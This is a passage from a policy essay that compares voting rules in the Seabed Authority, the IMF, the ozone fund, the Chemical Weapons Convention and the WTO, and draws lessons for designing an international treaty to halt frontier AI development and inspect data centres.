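An emergency order to suspend a mine apparently falls under the ordinary rule for matters of substance, so three investors could block it even after the mine began to do serious damage. Two investors could get the mine approved in the first place. If an AI treaty copied these rules for exemptions, a few states could get a risky training run approved and then block an order to stop it.

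### Concessions to a state that never joined

The 1982 convention had almost the same five groups but no chambers. President Reagan refused to sign it. He objected that the United States would have too little say for what it had at stake, that mining companies would have to share their technology, and that later amendments could bind the United States without its consent. Britain and West Germany did not sign either.

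By July 1994, 61 states had ratified the convention, nearly all of them developing countries, according to the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission to the Council* (1994). The convention was due to take effect that November without most of the states that could pay for the Authority or mine the seabed. Developing countries would have had a large majority in an institution with little money and nothing to regulate, so they agreed to change the terms.

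The 1994 agreement added the chambers. It also removed the limits on production, the duty to share technology, the amendment procedure that Reagan disliked, and the members' duty to finance a mine for the Authority's own company. It reserved a seat in the consumers' chamber for the state with the largest economy on the day the convention took effect, which was the United States. The United States would keep its claim to the seat even if another economy overtook it. In that seat, it would need two of the other three consumers to block an ordinary decision, but it could block mining regulations on its own.

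The agreement could enter into force once 40 states had accepted it, including at least seven from a list of states with a stake in seabed mining, at least five of them developed countries. No single state could delay its entry into force, whereas any of 44 states can delay that of the nuclear test ban treaty. Australia's delegate said the agreement would create the conditions for universal participation, according to the UN General Assembly's *Official Records Forty-eighth Session 100th Meeting* (1994). Most rich countries joined in the following years.

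President Clinton signed the agreement in 1994, but the United States has not ratified it. Ratification needs two-thirds of the Senate, and the full Senate has never voted on it. In 2012, 34 senators declared their opposition, just enough to defeat it. Forethought suggests that the United States stayed out because the Authority refused weighted votes. This is doubtful, because the Clinton administration signed the agreement with the chambers in it. Many of the senators objected to giving an international body any authority over American companies, so a larger share of the votes would probably not have changed their minds.

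The seat is still reserved for the United States. In July 2026 the Assembly re-elected Italy to the consumers' group until 2030, on the understanding that Italy would give up its place if the United States joined the Authority.

Developing countries made their concessions before the US Senate had agreed to anything, and could not withdraw them when it failed to act. Non-leading states negotiating a halt could avoid this by making special voting rights conditional. For example, a leading state might receive its reserved seat only once it ratified, and the chambers designed to attract it might lapse if it had not joined within five years.

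### The unfinished mining code

The need for consensus has not stopped the Authority from regulating exploration. It adopted rules for three types of mineral deposit between 2000 and 2012, and 21 exploration contracts were in force in March 2026. Commercial mining needs further rules, which the Council has been negotiating for many years. In July 2025 it finished its second reading of 107 draft regulations, but members still disputed many passages, according to IISD's *ISA Council to engage in intersessional work on deep sea mining code* (2025). A year later the Council worked on a third version but did not finish it, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). It asked the staff for a timetable and will meet again in March 2027.

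By then 46 states were calling for a moratorium or a precautionary pause on deep-sea mining until scientists knew more about the damage it would do. They are about a quarter of the members, far too few to pass a moratorium. But any one of them on the Council can hold up the mining code by objecting, and the resulting delay, which looks like paralysis to a mining company, is a success for them.

Their position is less secure than it seems. Under the 1994 agreement, a state whose company wants to mine can ask the Council to finish the rules within two years. If the Council misses that deadline and a mining application is pending, it must "consider and provisionally approve" the plan without finished rules. Nauru, a Pacific island state that sponsors a mining company, made such a request in 2021, and the deadline passed in July 2023. Governments disagree about whether this wording obliges the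 Council to approve a plan. Nobody has tested the wording, because no company has applied to the Authority for permission to mine.

If the experts did recommend a plan, supporters of a pause probably could not stop it. France and Germany want a pause, but they are only half of the investors' chamber and would need India or South Korea to join them. They would also need the support of three of China, Italy, Japan and Russia.

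The Assembly can decide matters of substance by a two-thirds vote, but it also prefers consensus. In 2024 Chile proposed talks on a general policy to protect the marine environment. China, Saudi Arabia and the African states answered that the matter belonged to the Council, and Chile withdrew the draft, according to The Jakarta Post's *Deep sea mining opponents suffer major setback* (2024). The proposal returned in 2025 for a third consecutive session, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–25 July 2025* (2025) notes, and members were still divided. A vote would not have settled much, because the Assembly must base its decision on the Council's recommendation on any matter that the Council can also decide.

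So the chambers have had little to do with the deadlock. The consensus rule for regulations and the habit of not voting explain more of it. The subject is also hard, because members are trying to put a price on damage to ecosystems that scientists have barely studied.

### Mining without the Authority

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to speed up seabed mining in and beyond American waters, under an American law of 1980 that had been largely dormant. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through its American subsidiary to mine in the Pacific. The Authority's Secretary-General, Leticia Carvalho, had already warned that mining without the Authority's permission would violate international law. The United States has not ratified the convention and does not accept that the Authority can bind it.

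The Authority has issued exploration contracts for 25 years. By October 2026, companies had applied for or received rights from the United States to an area half as large as the one the Authority had designated in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, the main mining region between Mexico and Hawaii, according to The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* (2026). Most of the applications were less than eighteen months old. About 80,000 square kilometres of the areas sought outside the Authority overlap with areas it had reserved for its own company and for developing countries.

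The United States had approved none of the new applications by July. Its ocean agency has since certified The Metals Company's exploration application, a step towards a licence, and two conservation groups sued over the certification in September (Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026)). The company expected a decision on its licence and mining permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Commercial mining has not begun anywhere.

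In November the United States also awarded its first exploration leases in its own federal waters, where the Authority has no jurisdiction (Tomassoni, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, 2026). At the end of the month a federal court halted mining plans in the Pacific because regulators had not assessed the risks to endangered species (Common Dreams, *After First Deep-Sea Mining Auction, Court Affirms 'Reckless' Trump Plan Violates US*, 2026). American courts may well restrain the US government more than the Authority does.

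The Authority's members reaffirmed in July 2026 that it alone may regulate mining on the international seabed, but they could not agree even to ask the responsible tribunal for its opinion on mining outside the system. They have not penalised The Metals Company, two of whose subsidiaries hold exploration contracts from the Authority. When the Authority asked its contractors whether they were complying with its rules, these two subsidiaries went to the tribunal, which ordered the Authority to explain its questions and follow due process. The same month, the Council extended one of the two contracts. Greenpeace complained that data gathered under the contracts had helped the company prepare its American application, and that the contracts kept competitors off the same sites. The company could therefore benefit from the Authority's rules while preparing to mine without its permission.

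The states that want a pause can block the Authority's mining code, but they have no vote on what the United States permits. Blocking the code may have made the American route more attractive, since many contractors have slowed their work and blame the missing rules. The delay was probably not the main reason for the executive order, which aimed to make the United States less dependent on rivals for minerals, and a finished code might not have kept The Metals Company inside the Authority's system. Still, a veto that delays a decision gives those who want it a reason to leave the institution, and a leading state can offer them an alternative.

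### Why leaving an AI halt would be different

If the United States mines part of the Pacific, other states lose minerals and the seabed is damaged, but the Authority can still regulate the rest of the seabed. If a leading state left a halt and built superintelligence, the halt would have failed for everyone. The halt treaty should therefore not take effect until both the United States and China have ratified it, even though this lets either of them block it. The 1994 formula, which required some of the states on a list to ratify but no particular one, would suit the chip suppliers better.

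States would also be more tempted to leave an institution that halts AI than to leave the Seabed Authority. Nobody has yet made money by mining the deep seabed, whereas frontier AI already brings in large revenues and may bring military advantages. AI development would also be easier to hide than mining. A mining ship works in the open for months and has to land its cargo in a port, while a secret training run could take place inside a building with enough electricity.

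On the other hand, the Authority's members can do little to stop an American company from mining. A halt treaty could require chip suppliers to stop selling to a state that left, much as the ozone treaty banned trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that hadn't joined.

### Four chambers for AI

A halt institution could give a chamber to each of the four kinds of states whose interests differ most. The chamber sizes and members below are only an example, and they assume a council of 24 in which a decision needs 16 votes.

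| Chamber | Seats | Possible members | Votes that block | Measures it might block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States with frontier laboratories | 2 | United States, China | 2 | Inspections of their data centres |
| Chip suppliers | 4 | Netherlands, South Korea, Japan, Germany | 3 | Bans on chip research |
| Large users of AI | 6 | India, Britain, France, Brazil, Indonesia, United Arab Emirates | 4 | Lower ceilings that affect their companies |
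| States with little AI capacity | 12 | Kenya, Bangladesh, Malawi and nine others | 7 | Exemptions that benefit only rich states |

Under the Seabed Authority's rule, about 6% of possible coalitions could pass a measure. That is more than twice the figure for the Authority's own Council, but less than the 8.6% for the ozone fund's committee.

The wording of the voting rule matters most in the smallest chamber, which would contain only the United States and China. If a majority of each chamber had to approve a measure, either country could block it alone, as in a donor group of two. If a chamber could block a measure only when a majority of its members opposed it, as in the Seabed Authority, both would have to object. The United States could then veto an inspection of its own data centres only if China also opposed the inspection, which China would have little reason to do. Both countries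 would presumably ask for the rule requiring majority approval, and non-leading states should resist it for inspections.

The two leaders could still agree to block every inspection. To prevent this, the treaty could apply the Authority's rule for mining plans to inspections. An inspection recommended by the technical staff would go ahead unless two-thirds of the council, including a majority of every chamber, voted to stop it. China's vote alone could then ensure an inspection in the United States, and the United States' vote alone could ensure one in China. If the two colluded, two of the four chip suppliers could still keep the inspection from being blocked. The rule makes it too easy to open a mine, but its bias towards approval would be useful for inspecting data centres.

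Chip suppliers would gain a great deal if their votes were counted separately. The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could together stop a ban on research into better chipmaking machines, even if the other 21 members wanted it. They might not cooperate without this power. But all three are close to the United States, which might persuade them to block measures on its behalf. China could try the same with the poorest states, and would need seven of their twelve votes.

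An AI treaty could fix the members of the first chamber on the day it took effect, as the 1994 agreement did for the largest economy, to avoid rewarding states for building laboratories. Large users could qualify for their chamber by their share of world spending on AI, much as the Authority's consumers need more than 2% of the world's consumption or imports. The treaty should also forbid states from changing chambers every year, because the Dutch practice of borrowing seats would be much riskier where one vote could decide whether inspectors enter a data centre.

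## Whether voting rights make institutions more legitimate

Governments care about more than votes when they decide whether to join an institution. The United States has never taken the seat reserved for it at the Seabed Authority, while Malawi belongs to the IMF with 0.06% of the votes. Membership lists are therefore weak evidence of how much votes themselves matter. To isolate the effect of votes, researchers have described international organisations to citizens and officials, changing one feature at a time. Most of these experiments measure *perceived* legitimacy, meaning whether people think an institution uses its authority properly, rather than whether states have good reason to obey it.

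### Equal say and public confidence

*Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) reports a late-2016 survey of about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. Some respondents read a short favourable statement about an organisation, for example that the UN holds its meetings about military conflicts in public. A control group read no statement. Everyone then rated their confidence in the organisation from 0 to 10. The survey covered the UN's work on military conflict, its work on climate change, and the IMF. Respondents were assigned to the groups at random, so a difference between the groups' average ratings most likely came from the statement.

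| Quality described | Average rise in confidence |
|---|---|
| Good effects on democracy within countries | 0.528 |
| Efficient decisions | 0.460 |
| Open decisions | 0.425 |
| Equal distribution of benefits | 0.383 |
| Effective problem-solving | 0.368 |
| Equal say in decisions | 0.256 |

Equal say had the smallest effect, equivalent to about one respondent in four moving up by one point. When Dellmuth and colleagues analysed the three cases separately, it had no statistically significant effect in any of them, even for the IMF, where the other five qualities all did. Each case had a smaller sample, which makes effects harder to detect, so these results do not show that the effect was zero.

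Procedure in general raised respondents' confidence more than equal say did. They gained more confidence from reading that an organisation decided efficiently or openly than from reading that it solved problems. A halt institution might therefore win more public approval by acting promptly and publishing its reasons than by giving every state the same vote. It could publish how members voted on an inspection, though not what inspectors saw inside a data centre.

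The experiment may understate how much voting rights add to legitimacy. Respondents read each statement only once, and all the statements were favourable, although people usually react more strongly to bad news. Citizens of a non-leading state would be more likely to hear that two foreign powers control the rules than that their country has an equal say. Dellmuth and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Tana Johnson, which found that organisations lose perceived legitimacy when they give major states such as the United States and Russia a special say.

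People may also expect more of institutions that have more power. Five of the six qualities affected confidence in the IMF, two affected confidence in the UN's work on security, and none affected confidence in its work on climate, possibly because the IMF can impose far more on states than the UN climate talks can. If so, citizens would hold a halt institution to demanding standards, because it could close a country's data centres. But three cases are too few to establish this pattern, and people may have reacted more to new information about the IMF because they knew less about it.

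### Whether people mind being outvoted

Majority voting lets an institution bind a country that voted no, and politicians often assume that the public would resent this. Anderson, Bernauer and Kachi (2017), in *Towards a More Nuanced Understanding of How International Pooling of Authority*, tested this assumption on 1,600 people each in Germany and the United States. Respondents read about a "Global Climate Conference" of 190 countries that decided either by consensus or by majority. Its decisions took effect either automatically or only after the national legislature approved them. Respondents said whether the conference served an important role in society and whether it should continue to make decisions.

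None of the combinations made a significant difference to the average answer, but the results are imprecise. For the change from consensus with legislative approval to majority voting with automatic effect, the 95% confidence interval for the effect on agreement that the conference served an important role ran from −5 to 13 percentage points in the United States and from −15 to 3 in Germany. Both ranges include shifts large enough to matter in a close ratification debate.

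Most respondents understood what they had read. In both countries, they thought automatic decisions gave their government less control. Americans also thought majority voting gave their government less control than consensus, but Germans saw no significant difference, perhaps because they are used to majority votes in the European Union. The published version, *Does international pooling of authority affect the perceived legitimacy of global governance?* (2018), concludes that governments may be able to transfer more authority than they think, provided people believe the institution works well and follows good procedures.

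This is mildly encouraging for inspections decided by majority vote. However, foreign inspectors in a military data centre might provoke more opposition than a carbon emissions target. The experiment also took place in two large, rich countries, which would have plenty of influence in most institutions under any voting rule. People in less influential countries, such as Kenya, might feel differently about being outvoted.

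### Why publics disagree about vetoes

*Public opinion on institutional designs for the United Nations*, by Ghassim, Koenig-Archibugi and Cabrera, reports a 2019 survey that showed 7,610 people in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States pairs of "alternative United Nations" and asked them to choose between the whole designs. The designs varied in nine ways, including who held vetoes, how countries shared the votes and what majority a decision needed. With enough such choices, researchers can estimate how much each feature raises or lowers the chance that people choose a design.

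In all six countries, the least popular option was to make UN decisions binding only on states that choose to accept them, according to the researchers' summary in Good Authority, *Global citizens want a stronger and more democratic United Nations*. Respondents wanted binding decisions on important economic and environmental matters as well as on security. They also liked the idea of a second UN chamber elected directly by citizens. None of the draft AI treaties includes such a chamber.

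Democracy Without Borders' *International survey* (2022) reports that respondents in China, Russia and the United States tended to support keeping their own countries' vetoes, while those in Argentina, India and Spain were less keen on the existing vetoes. Both groups favoured giving vetoes to other important states. Respondents wanted the UN to do more, but this change would make it harder for it to act. In a halt institution, vetoes for India and Brazil might be popular, but they would allow two more governments to stop an inspection.

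Ghassim and colleagues also found that people's preferences depended on whether their own country would gain or lose influence. Negotiators are therefore unlikely to find a distribution of votes that every public considers fair. Countries may agree more easily on a procedure for revising the distribution, since nobody can be sure which countries will gain from it in twenty years.

A seat may also improve how a country's citizens see an institution. Clark, Mikulaschek and Morse (2024) argue in *A Seat at the Table* that citizens view the UN more favourably when their country joins the Security Council for a temporary term, partly because they may prefer organisations in which their country has influence. If so, rotating seats could win some goodwill in many countries, although a state that waits decades for its turn would gain little.

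All this concerns citizens, whose approval does not guarantee their government's consent. A government can refuse a treaty its citizens support or sign one they oppose, and Chinese citizens cannot vote theirs out for doing either. Public opinion matters more where a legislature must ratify the treaty, because a minority of legislators can be enough to block it, as 34 American senators did with the Law of the Sea Convention. Even then, people who approve of an institution in a five-minute survey may change their minds if it closes a local employer.

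### What officials expect states to do

For *How Do International Organizations Elicit Compliance?* (2024), Tokhi, Binder and Ebetürk surveyed 978 officials from 35 international organisations in 2021. Such officials have watched governments comply with rules and evade them. The researchers asked them whether member states would comply with the rules of an invented organisation, and randomly varied four of its features. Answers ran from −2 (states would not comply) to 2 (they would comply fully), with "don't know" counted as 0.

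| Change in the organisation | Effect on expected compliance |
|---|---|
| Economic sanctions in place of naming and shaming | 0.170 |
| All states can take part in decisions, in place of domination by a few powerful ones | 0.145 |
| The organisation's own inspections and other sources, added to states' reports | 0.076, not significant |
| Outside experts work with the staff | 0.060, not significant |

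Participation and economic sanctions have similarly small effects, and the difference between them is well within the margin of error. An effect of 0.145 is equivalent to about seven officials in a hundred switching from expecting states to "barely comply" to expecting them to "comply".

The experiment also compared domination with a chance to take part, which is a much lower standard than equal votes. The book's council of fifteen, with its conference of all members, would probably meet that standard, and the Seabed Authority's chambers might, although they give some states far more power than others. MIRI's council of the United States and China probably would not. The experiment therefore supports giving every state a real part in decisions, but provides little evidence about how many votes each should have.

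The weak result for inspections does not justify leaving them out of a halt. The officials were judging an organisation with no specified policy area. States can often see whether others keep trade or climate promises, but a secret training run is much harder to detect from outside. The estimate for inspections is also uncertain enough that the true effect could be as large as the one for participation.

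Tokhi and colleagues invited about 12,000 officials, and only 8.4% responded. Those who did may care unusually strongly about fair procedure, or may share the common view among international civil servants that great powers interfere too much. Respondents were also predicting compliance rather than observing it. Ideally, Tokhi and colleagues would have compared their answers with those of people in national governments, who would have to decide whether to let inspectors in.

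Other evidence suggests that what makes an organisation seem legitimate does not necessarily make it seem effective. *Who performs better?* (Panke, Polat and Hohlstein, 2022) used a survey to compare how legitimate and how effective 49 organisations seemed. Those with independent secretariats seemed better at solving problems. Regional organisations seemed more legitimate than global ones, and organisations that gave companies, campaign groups and other non-state actors access to decisions seemed more legitimate than those that did not. Deliberation among diplomats, unlike most other factors, was linked to both legitimacy and effectiveness. A halt institution has to be global, so it would lack the regional advantage. It could still let states argue their case before a vote, as long as the treaty limited debate time when an inspection was urgent.

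### Which rules founders choose

There is little evidence that democracies choose different voting rules from autocracies, though one might expect them to insist on equal votes if governments thought these were essential to legitimacy. *Balancing design objectives* (Blake and Payton, 2015) sorted the rules of 266 intergovernmental organisations into unanimity, majority voting and weighted voting. According to Forethought's summary, smaller organisations were more likely to require unanimity, but how democratic the founding members were had no significant effect on the rule they chose. *Democracy, Autocracy, and the Design of International Organizations* (Tallberg and Vikberg, 2024) likewise notes that earlier research found limited support for the idea that democracies and autocracies design organisations differently.

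These choices show what founders could agree on, which may differ from what works best. Security organisations often require unanimity, perhaps because powerful states would not join otherwise, and those states may then block the decisions that matter most. The data also cover only organisations that governments managed to create, so they would omit a voting rule that had ruined every negotiation where it was proposed.

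### Influence before the vote

Malis, Rosendorff and Smith (2026), in *The Limits of Expertise in International Organizations*, explain why formal votes matter even though most of these bodies prefer consensus and powerful states can get their way in private. Under the IMF's rules, the chair of its Executive Board is to find the "sense of the meeting" in place of a formal vote. In practice, this means a position backed by directors who have enough votes to win if a formal vote were held. Payton similarly describes governments in consensus bodies as bargaining in "the shadow of the vote".

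Malis and colleagues built a mathematical model of a development bank in which the staff propose projects and the members approve them by simple majority. One powerful state has a share α of the votes, and α is less than half. If it supports a project, the project also needs the support of this fraction of the other members' votes:

(1 − 2α) / (2 − 2α)

If the powerful state is opposed, the fraction rises to 1 / (2 − 2α).

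| Powerful state's share of the votes | Others needed if it agrees | Others needed if it objects |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49% | 51% |
| 16%, roughly the US share in the World Bank | 40% | 60% |
| 40% | 17% | 83% |

The staff want to avoid wasted work and embarrassing defeats. Let c be the effort of preparing a proposal, ψ the value of its success, and ρ the additional harm to their reputation if it is defeated. They make the proposal only when its chance of success is at least (c + ρ) / (ψ + ρ). With invented values of c = 1, ψ = 5 and ρ = 3, they need a 50% chance of success. If ρ is 11 instead, they need a 75% chance.

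The staff therefore put forward weaker projects when the powerful state likes them and hold back better ones when it does not, even if nobody has asked them to. In a halt institution, they might avoid proposing inspections in the United States or China because they expected to lose the vote. The institution could then approve every inspection proposed without ever inspecting the places that most needed it. If a leading state had only one vote in fifty, its objection would barely affect the result, so if the staff were still cautious, it would have to be because of the state's money, chips or threats.

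Malis and colleagues review studies which found that the World Bank pays out aid faster to countries aligned with the United States, and that countries important to Washington get IMF loans with fewer conditions. One study of 3,111 IMF board discussions found that comments by the board's five most powerful members tracked their own trade and aid interests. *The global democratic deficit* (2026) links this pattern to unequal votes. About 70% of World Bank and IMF funds go to countries aligned with the G7, whereas UN bodies show no sign of favouring aligned countries. But the IMF and the UN do such different work that voting rules may not explain the difference.

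Powerful states can still put pressure on a small state that has an equal vote. In 1992 Zimbabwe reversed its position in the Security Council after it faced new IMF loan conditions for voting against an American-sponsored resolution on Iraq. A leading state could similarly threaten to withhold AI access from a member that voted for an inspection. But a vote can also benefit its holder because powerful states want to influence it. Countries tend to receive larger IMF loans while they hold a temporary Security Council seat, which suggests that powerful states are willing to pay for their support.

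A state with informal influence can still lose when it has no veto, as the United States did at international lenders. Between January 1977 and April 1978, these lenders voted on more than 500 loans. The United States opposed 10 and abstained on 17, and all 27 went ahead. From 1992 to 1996 it voted against more than 100 development-bank loans on environmental grounds, and nearly all of them passed. Staff may have dropped other loans that the United States disliked before they came to a vote, so these figures do not measure its whole influence.

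In the model, ordinary members can gain by giving a powerful state some extra votes, a result that may appeal to the leading states. Members gain because the staff then propose more projects and the powerful state has a reason to stay, but if it gets too many votes, the others no longer have one. The argument could apply to a halt's budget and benefits. It works poorly for inspections, because the leading states would be the main targets and each extra vote would make them harder to inspect.

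### Whether benefits and security matter more

Much of this evidence supports the view that negotiators should worry less about votes. Equal say had the smallest effect on public confidence, and majority voting had no detectable effect on average. Money also seems to have drawn more states into the IMF and the ozone treaty than votes did. Security could be an even stronger reason to join, since a government that believed superintelligence might kill its whole population would presumably accept protection from an institution in which it had no vote. On this view, non-leading states should use their bargaining power to get AI access, money and security guarantees, and let the leaders run the inspections.

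The security argument is powerful only for governments that already fear advanced AI. Many non-leading states are now asking for more AI, and a government that doubts the danger will see a halt run by the United States and China mainly as a way to keep it behind. Even a government that fears the technology may doubt that the two countries will inspect each other honestly, and it would then want a vote on inspections for its own safety.

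The comparison with the IMF is also weaker than it looks. Members of a halt have to restrain their companies every year and cooperate even when nobody is watching, whereas a borrower gains when a loan arrives and can judge the terms each time. Countries that join a halt for the money may not keep complying. In the officials' survey, which deals directly with compliance, having a part in decisions mattered nearly as much as economic sanctions. This evidence is modest, but it is more relevant to a halt than public confidence in the IMF.

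Votes and benefits are also hard to separate, because someone has to decide who receives the benefits. The leading states could promise generous access to legal AI to get signatures, then reduce it once other states had registered or disabled their chips. Money or equipment handed over at the start would not have this problem, but a provider can end access to AI models at any time. A state that has already given up its chips has little left to bargain with, so a vote that can block such cuts may be worth more to it than a promise of greater benefits.

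## The designs tested on the same four decisions

A state can use its vote to block cuts to benefits only if enough other states join it. The designs described so far are hard to compare on this point, because the IMF has 191 members, the ozone fund's committee has 14 and MIRI's council has two. To compare them, this section applies each design to the same invented membership of 100 states. Two are leading states, A and B. Eight are middle powers with chip factories, chipmaking machines or strong laboratories, and the other 90 have little of any of these.

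### Seven designs, one membership

The comparison assumes that all 100 states have joined, that every state with a vote casts it for or against, and that the technical staff will propose whatever the members want to decide. Each design also needs assumptions of its own.

| Design | How it applies to the 100 states |
|---|---|
| MIRI's council | A and B must both agree to everything. |
| The book's council | A, B and three middle powers have permanent seats, and the 90 fill ten elected ones. Eight votes pass a measure. A conference of all 100 sets the budget by simple majority. |
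| IMF votes | A has 17% of the votes, B 6%, each middle power 4% and each other state 0.5%. Inspections need a majority, money needs 70% and any change of limits needs 85%. |
| IAEA board | A, B, the eight middle powers and 25 of the 90 have one vote each. Money needs two-thirds and everything else a majority. |
| General Assembly | All 100 have one vote each, and everything needs two-thirds. |
| Ozone treaty | A, B and the middle powers are donors, and the 90 are recipients. Seven members from each side decide on inspections and money, with A and B among the donors' seven. All 100 states decide on limits. Everything needs two-thirds and a majority of each side. |
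| Seabed chambers | A council of 24 has chambers of 2, 4, 6 and 12, and A and B form the smallest. A measure needs 16 votes and fails if most of any chamber opposes it. |

The last row makes measures easier to pass than they would be in the real Seabed Authority, which would require consensus to change a limit or share out benefits. Each pair of numbers in the next table gives the size of the smallest group that can pass a measure, then the size of the smallest group that can block it.

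| Design | Inspect | Tighten limits | Relax limits | Money and benefits | The other 98 can outvote both leaders | Both leaders can outvote the other 98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's council | 2 / 1 | 2 / 1 | 2 / 1 | 2 / 1 | Never | Always |
| The book's council | 8 / 8 | 8 / 8 | 8 / 8 | 51 / 50 | Always | Never |
| IMF votes | 9 / 9 | 70 / 1 | 70 / 1 | 40 / 4 | On inspections and money | Never |
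| IAEA board | 18 / 18 | 18 / 18 | 18 / 18 | 24 / 12 | Always | Never |
| General Assembly | 67 / 34 | 67 / 34 | 67 / 34 | 67 / 34 | Always | Never |
| Ozone treaty | 10 / 4 | 67 / 5 | 67 / 5 | 10 / 4 | Always | Never |
| Seabed chambers | 16 / 2 | 16 / 2 | 16 / 2 | 16 / 2 | Never | Never |

Only MIRI's council lets the two leaders outvote the other 98 states. But those 98 will seldom all agree, and the 90 poorer ones have more to fear from the two leaders and eight middle powers voting together. With IMF votes, those ten states hold 55% and could send inspectors into any of the 90 even if all 90 objected. MIRI's council is the only other design in the table that allows this. With IMF votes, A could also single-handedly block any change of limits, but B could not.

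Suppose that 65 of the 100 states want inspectors to enter a data centre in A, and 65 want to raise the ceiling on training. If every decision needs a simple majority, both proposals pass, so the inspectors go in but the ceiling rises. If every decision needs two-thirds, both fail, so the ceiling stays where it is but the inspectors can't enter. No single threshold protects the halt in both cases, because both proposals have the same support. Weighted votes and chambers have the same problem unless the weights or chambers change between decisions.

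Some rules in the table work well for one decision but badly for another. The ozone treaty's double majority would make limits hard to relax, but it also lets five donors stop a tighter limit. A simple majority on the IAEA's board would make inspections fairly easy to order, but it would also let 18 board members raise the ceiling for the whole world. Requiring consensus for everything would be worse. Forethought notes that, in the survey by Panke and colleagues, organisations with consensus rules seemed less able to solve problems.

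### Inspections that go ahead unless members stop them

Even a simple majority may be hard to get for an inspection of a leading state, because many governments would be afraid to vote yes. Under a reverse voting rule, the inspection goes ahead unless enough members vote to stop it. The clearest example is in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX*, which lets any member request a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory.

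The requesting state sends its request to the Executive Council and the Director-General at the same time. The Director-General checks that the request is complete and begins preparations. The inspected state learns of the request at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive at its border. Meanwhile, the Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which requires three-quarters of all its members to find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the requesting state nor the inspected state may vote, and the Council's discussions may not delay the inspectors.

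The Council has 41 members, according to Space War's *Western powers seek condemnation of Syria over sarin attacks* (2020), so 31 must vote to stop an inspection. If the accuser and the accused both have seats, only 39 members can vote, and the inspection goes ahead if nine of them don't. Absent and undecided members therefore help the inspectors, whereas under an ordinary rule they would help the accused.

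The convention also protects the inspected state, which can shield sensitive equipment unrelated to chemical weapons and propose other ways to show that it has complied. Afterwards, the Council reviews whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection, and it can consider making an abusive accuser pay.

The two halt treaties copy the convention's challenge inspection but not its reverse rule. They also let the inspected state reject inspectors, as in *Article X* of If Anyone Builds It, whereas under the convention the Director-General chooses the team. A leading state could lose the vote and then reject every inspector on the list. The drafts should at least make states object when the institution compiles the list, before anyone has accused them.

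### Why nobody has requested one

No state has requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997, according to the *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention. OPCW inspectors have instead carried out other missions in Syria, Ukraine, Britain and elsewhere, under arrangements made for each case.

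The convention's members have preferred milder steps. In March 2026 France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain used Article IX to ask Russia for a formal clarification, which is due within ten days. Russia replied in eight days (OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524*, 2026), and France wrote to the Council again in May. Britain told the Council that Russia must answer the questions comprehensively (UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*). None of the five requested a challenge inspection, although Russia was very unlikely to have found the 31 votes needed to stop one.

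No government has ever made a request, so the Council has never had a chance to vote one down. The failure occurs earlier, when a government decides whether to accuse another. An accuser may have to reveal its intelligence, may look foolish if inspectors find nothing, and may face an inspection in return. The OPCW's staff cannot make the accusation for it, because the convention does not let them start an investigation (OPCW (2025)).

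A halt institution could avoid this by letting its own staff order inspections. The two drafts go partway, because their councils can propose an inspection based on the staff's analysis, without a request from any state. Inspecting some large data centres at random every year would be better still, because an inspection would then not imply an accusation.

In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France fired missiles at sites linked to Syria's chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) takes up a question from Paul Walker of the environmental group Green Cross, who asked why the United States had not requested an inspection if it knew enough about the sites to bomb them. The halt treaties could encourage the same choice. Both require a vote before an inspection but none before an attack on a superintelligence project,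 as in *Article XII* of If Anyone Builds It. A reverse rule for inspections would give a frightened government a quicker alternative to force.

Inspectors can still face practical obstacles after the vote is won. By May 2025, about a quarter of the OPCW's members required visas for its inspectors but had not given or promised the two-year visas that the convention calls for. Fifty-one had not named a point of entry, and 107 had provided no information about radio frequencies. MIRI's draft addresses part of this problem by suggesting that inspectors should be able to reach every large chip cluster from an international airport within 12 hours. A treaty could also withhold votes from members that had not arranged visas and flight clearances in advance.

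### How an ordinary vote undid the WTO's reverse rule

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have used a reverse rule many times. Under GATT, the earlier trade agreement, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling against it. This frustrated the United States in the 1980s, and it threatened to impose sanctions on its own. The WTO, founded in 1995, reversed the rule, so members adopt a panel's ruling unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. The same rule applies to opening a panel and authorising retaliation, according to Japan's trade ministry, METI.

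The loser can still appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, but members appoint its seven judges by ordinary consensus. The United States has blocked the appointments, arguing that dispute settlement departed from the agreed text and was never meant to make new rules (USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026)). Members have had no guaranteed access to a binding process with an appeal since December 11, 2019, according to EEAS's *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026* (2026).

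In February 2026 the United States blocked, for the 95th time, a proposal by 130 countries to fill the seats on the WTO Appellate Body (Kanth 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). It also appealed to the empty body against a ruling on its own tax credits, and the ruling cannot take effect because nobody can hear the appeal. Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* shows that the blockade has continued since.

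Countries still bring cases. On November 24 Brazil requested a panel on American duties (WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026)). The United States cannot block the panel indefinitely, but if it loses, it can appeal that ruling too.

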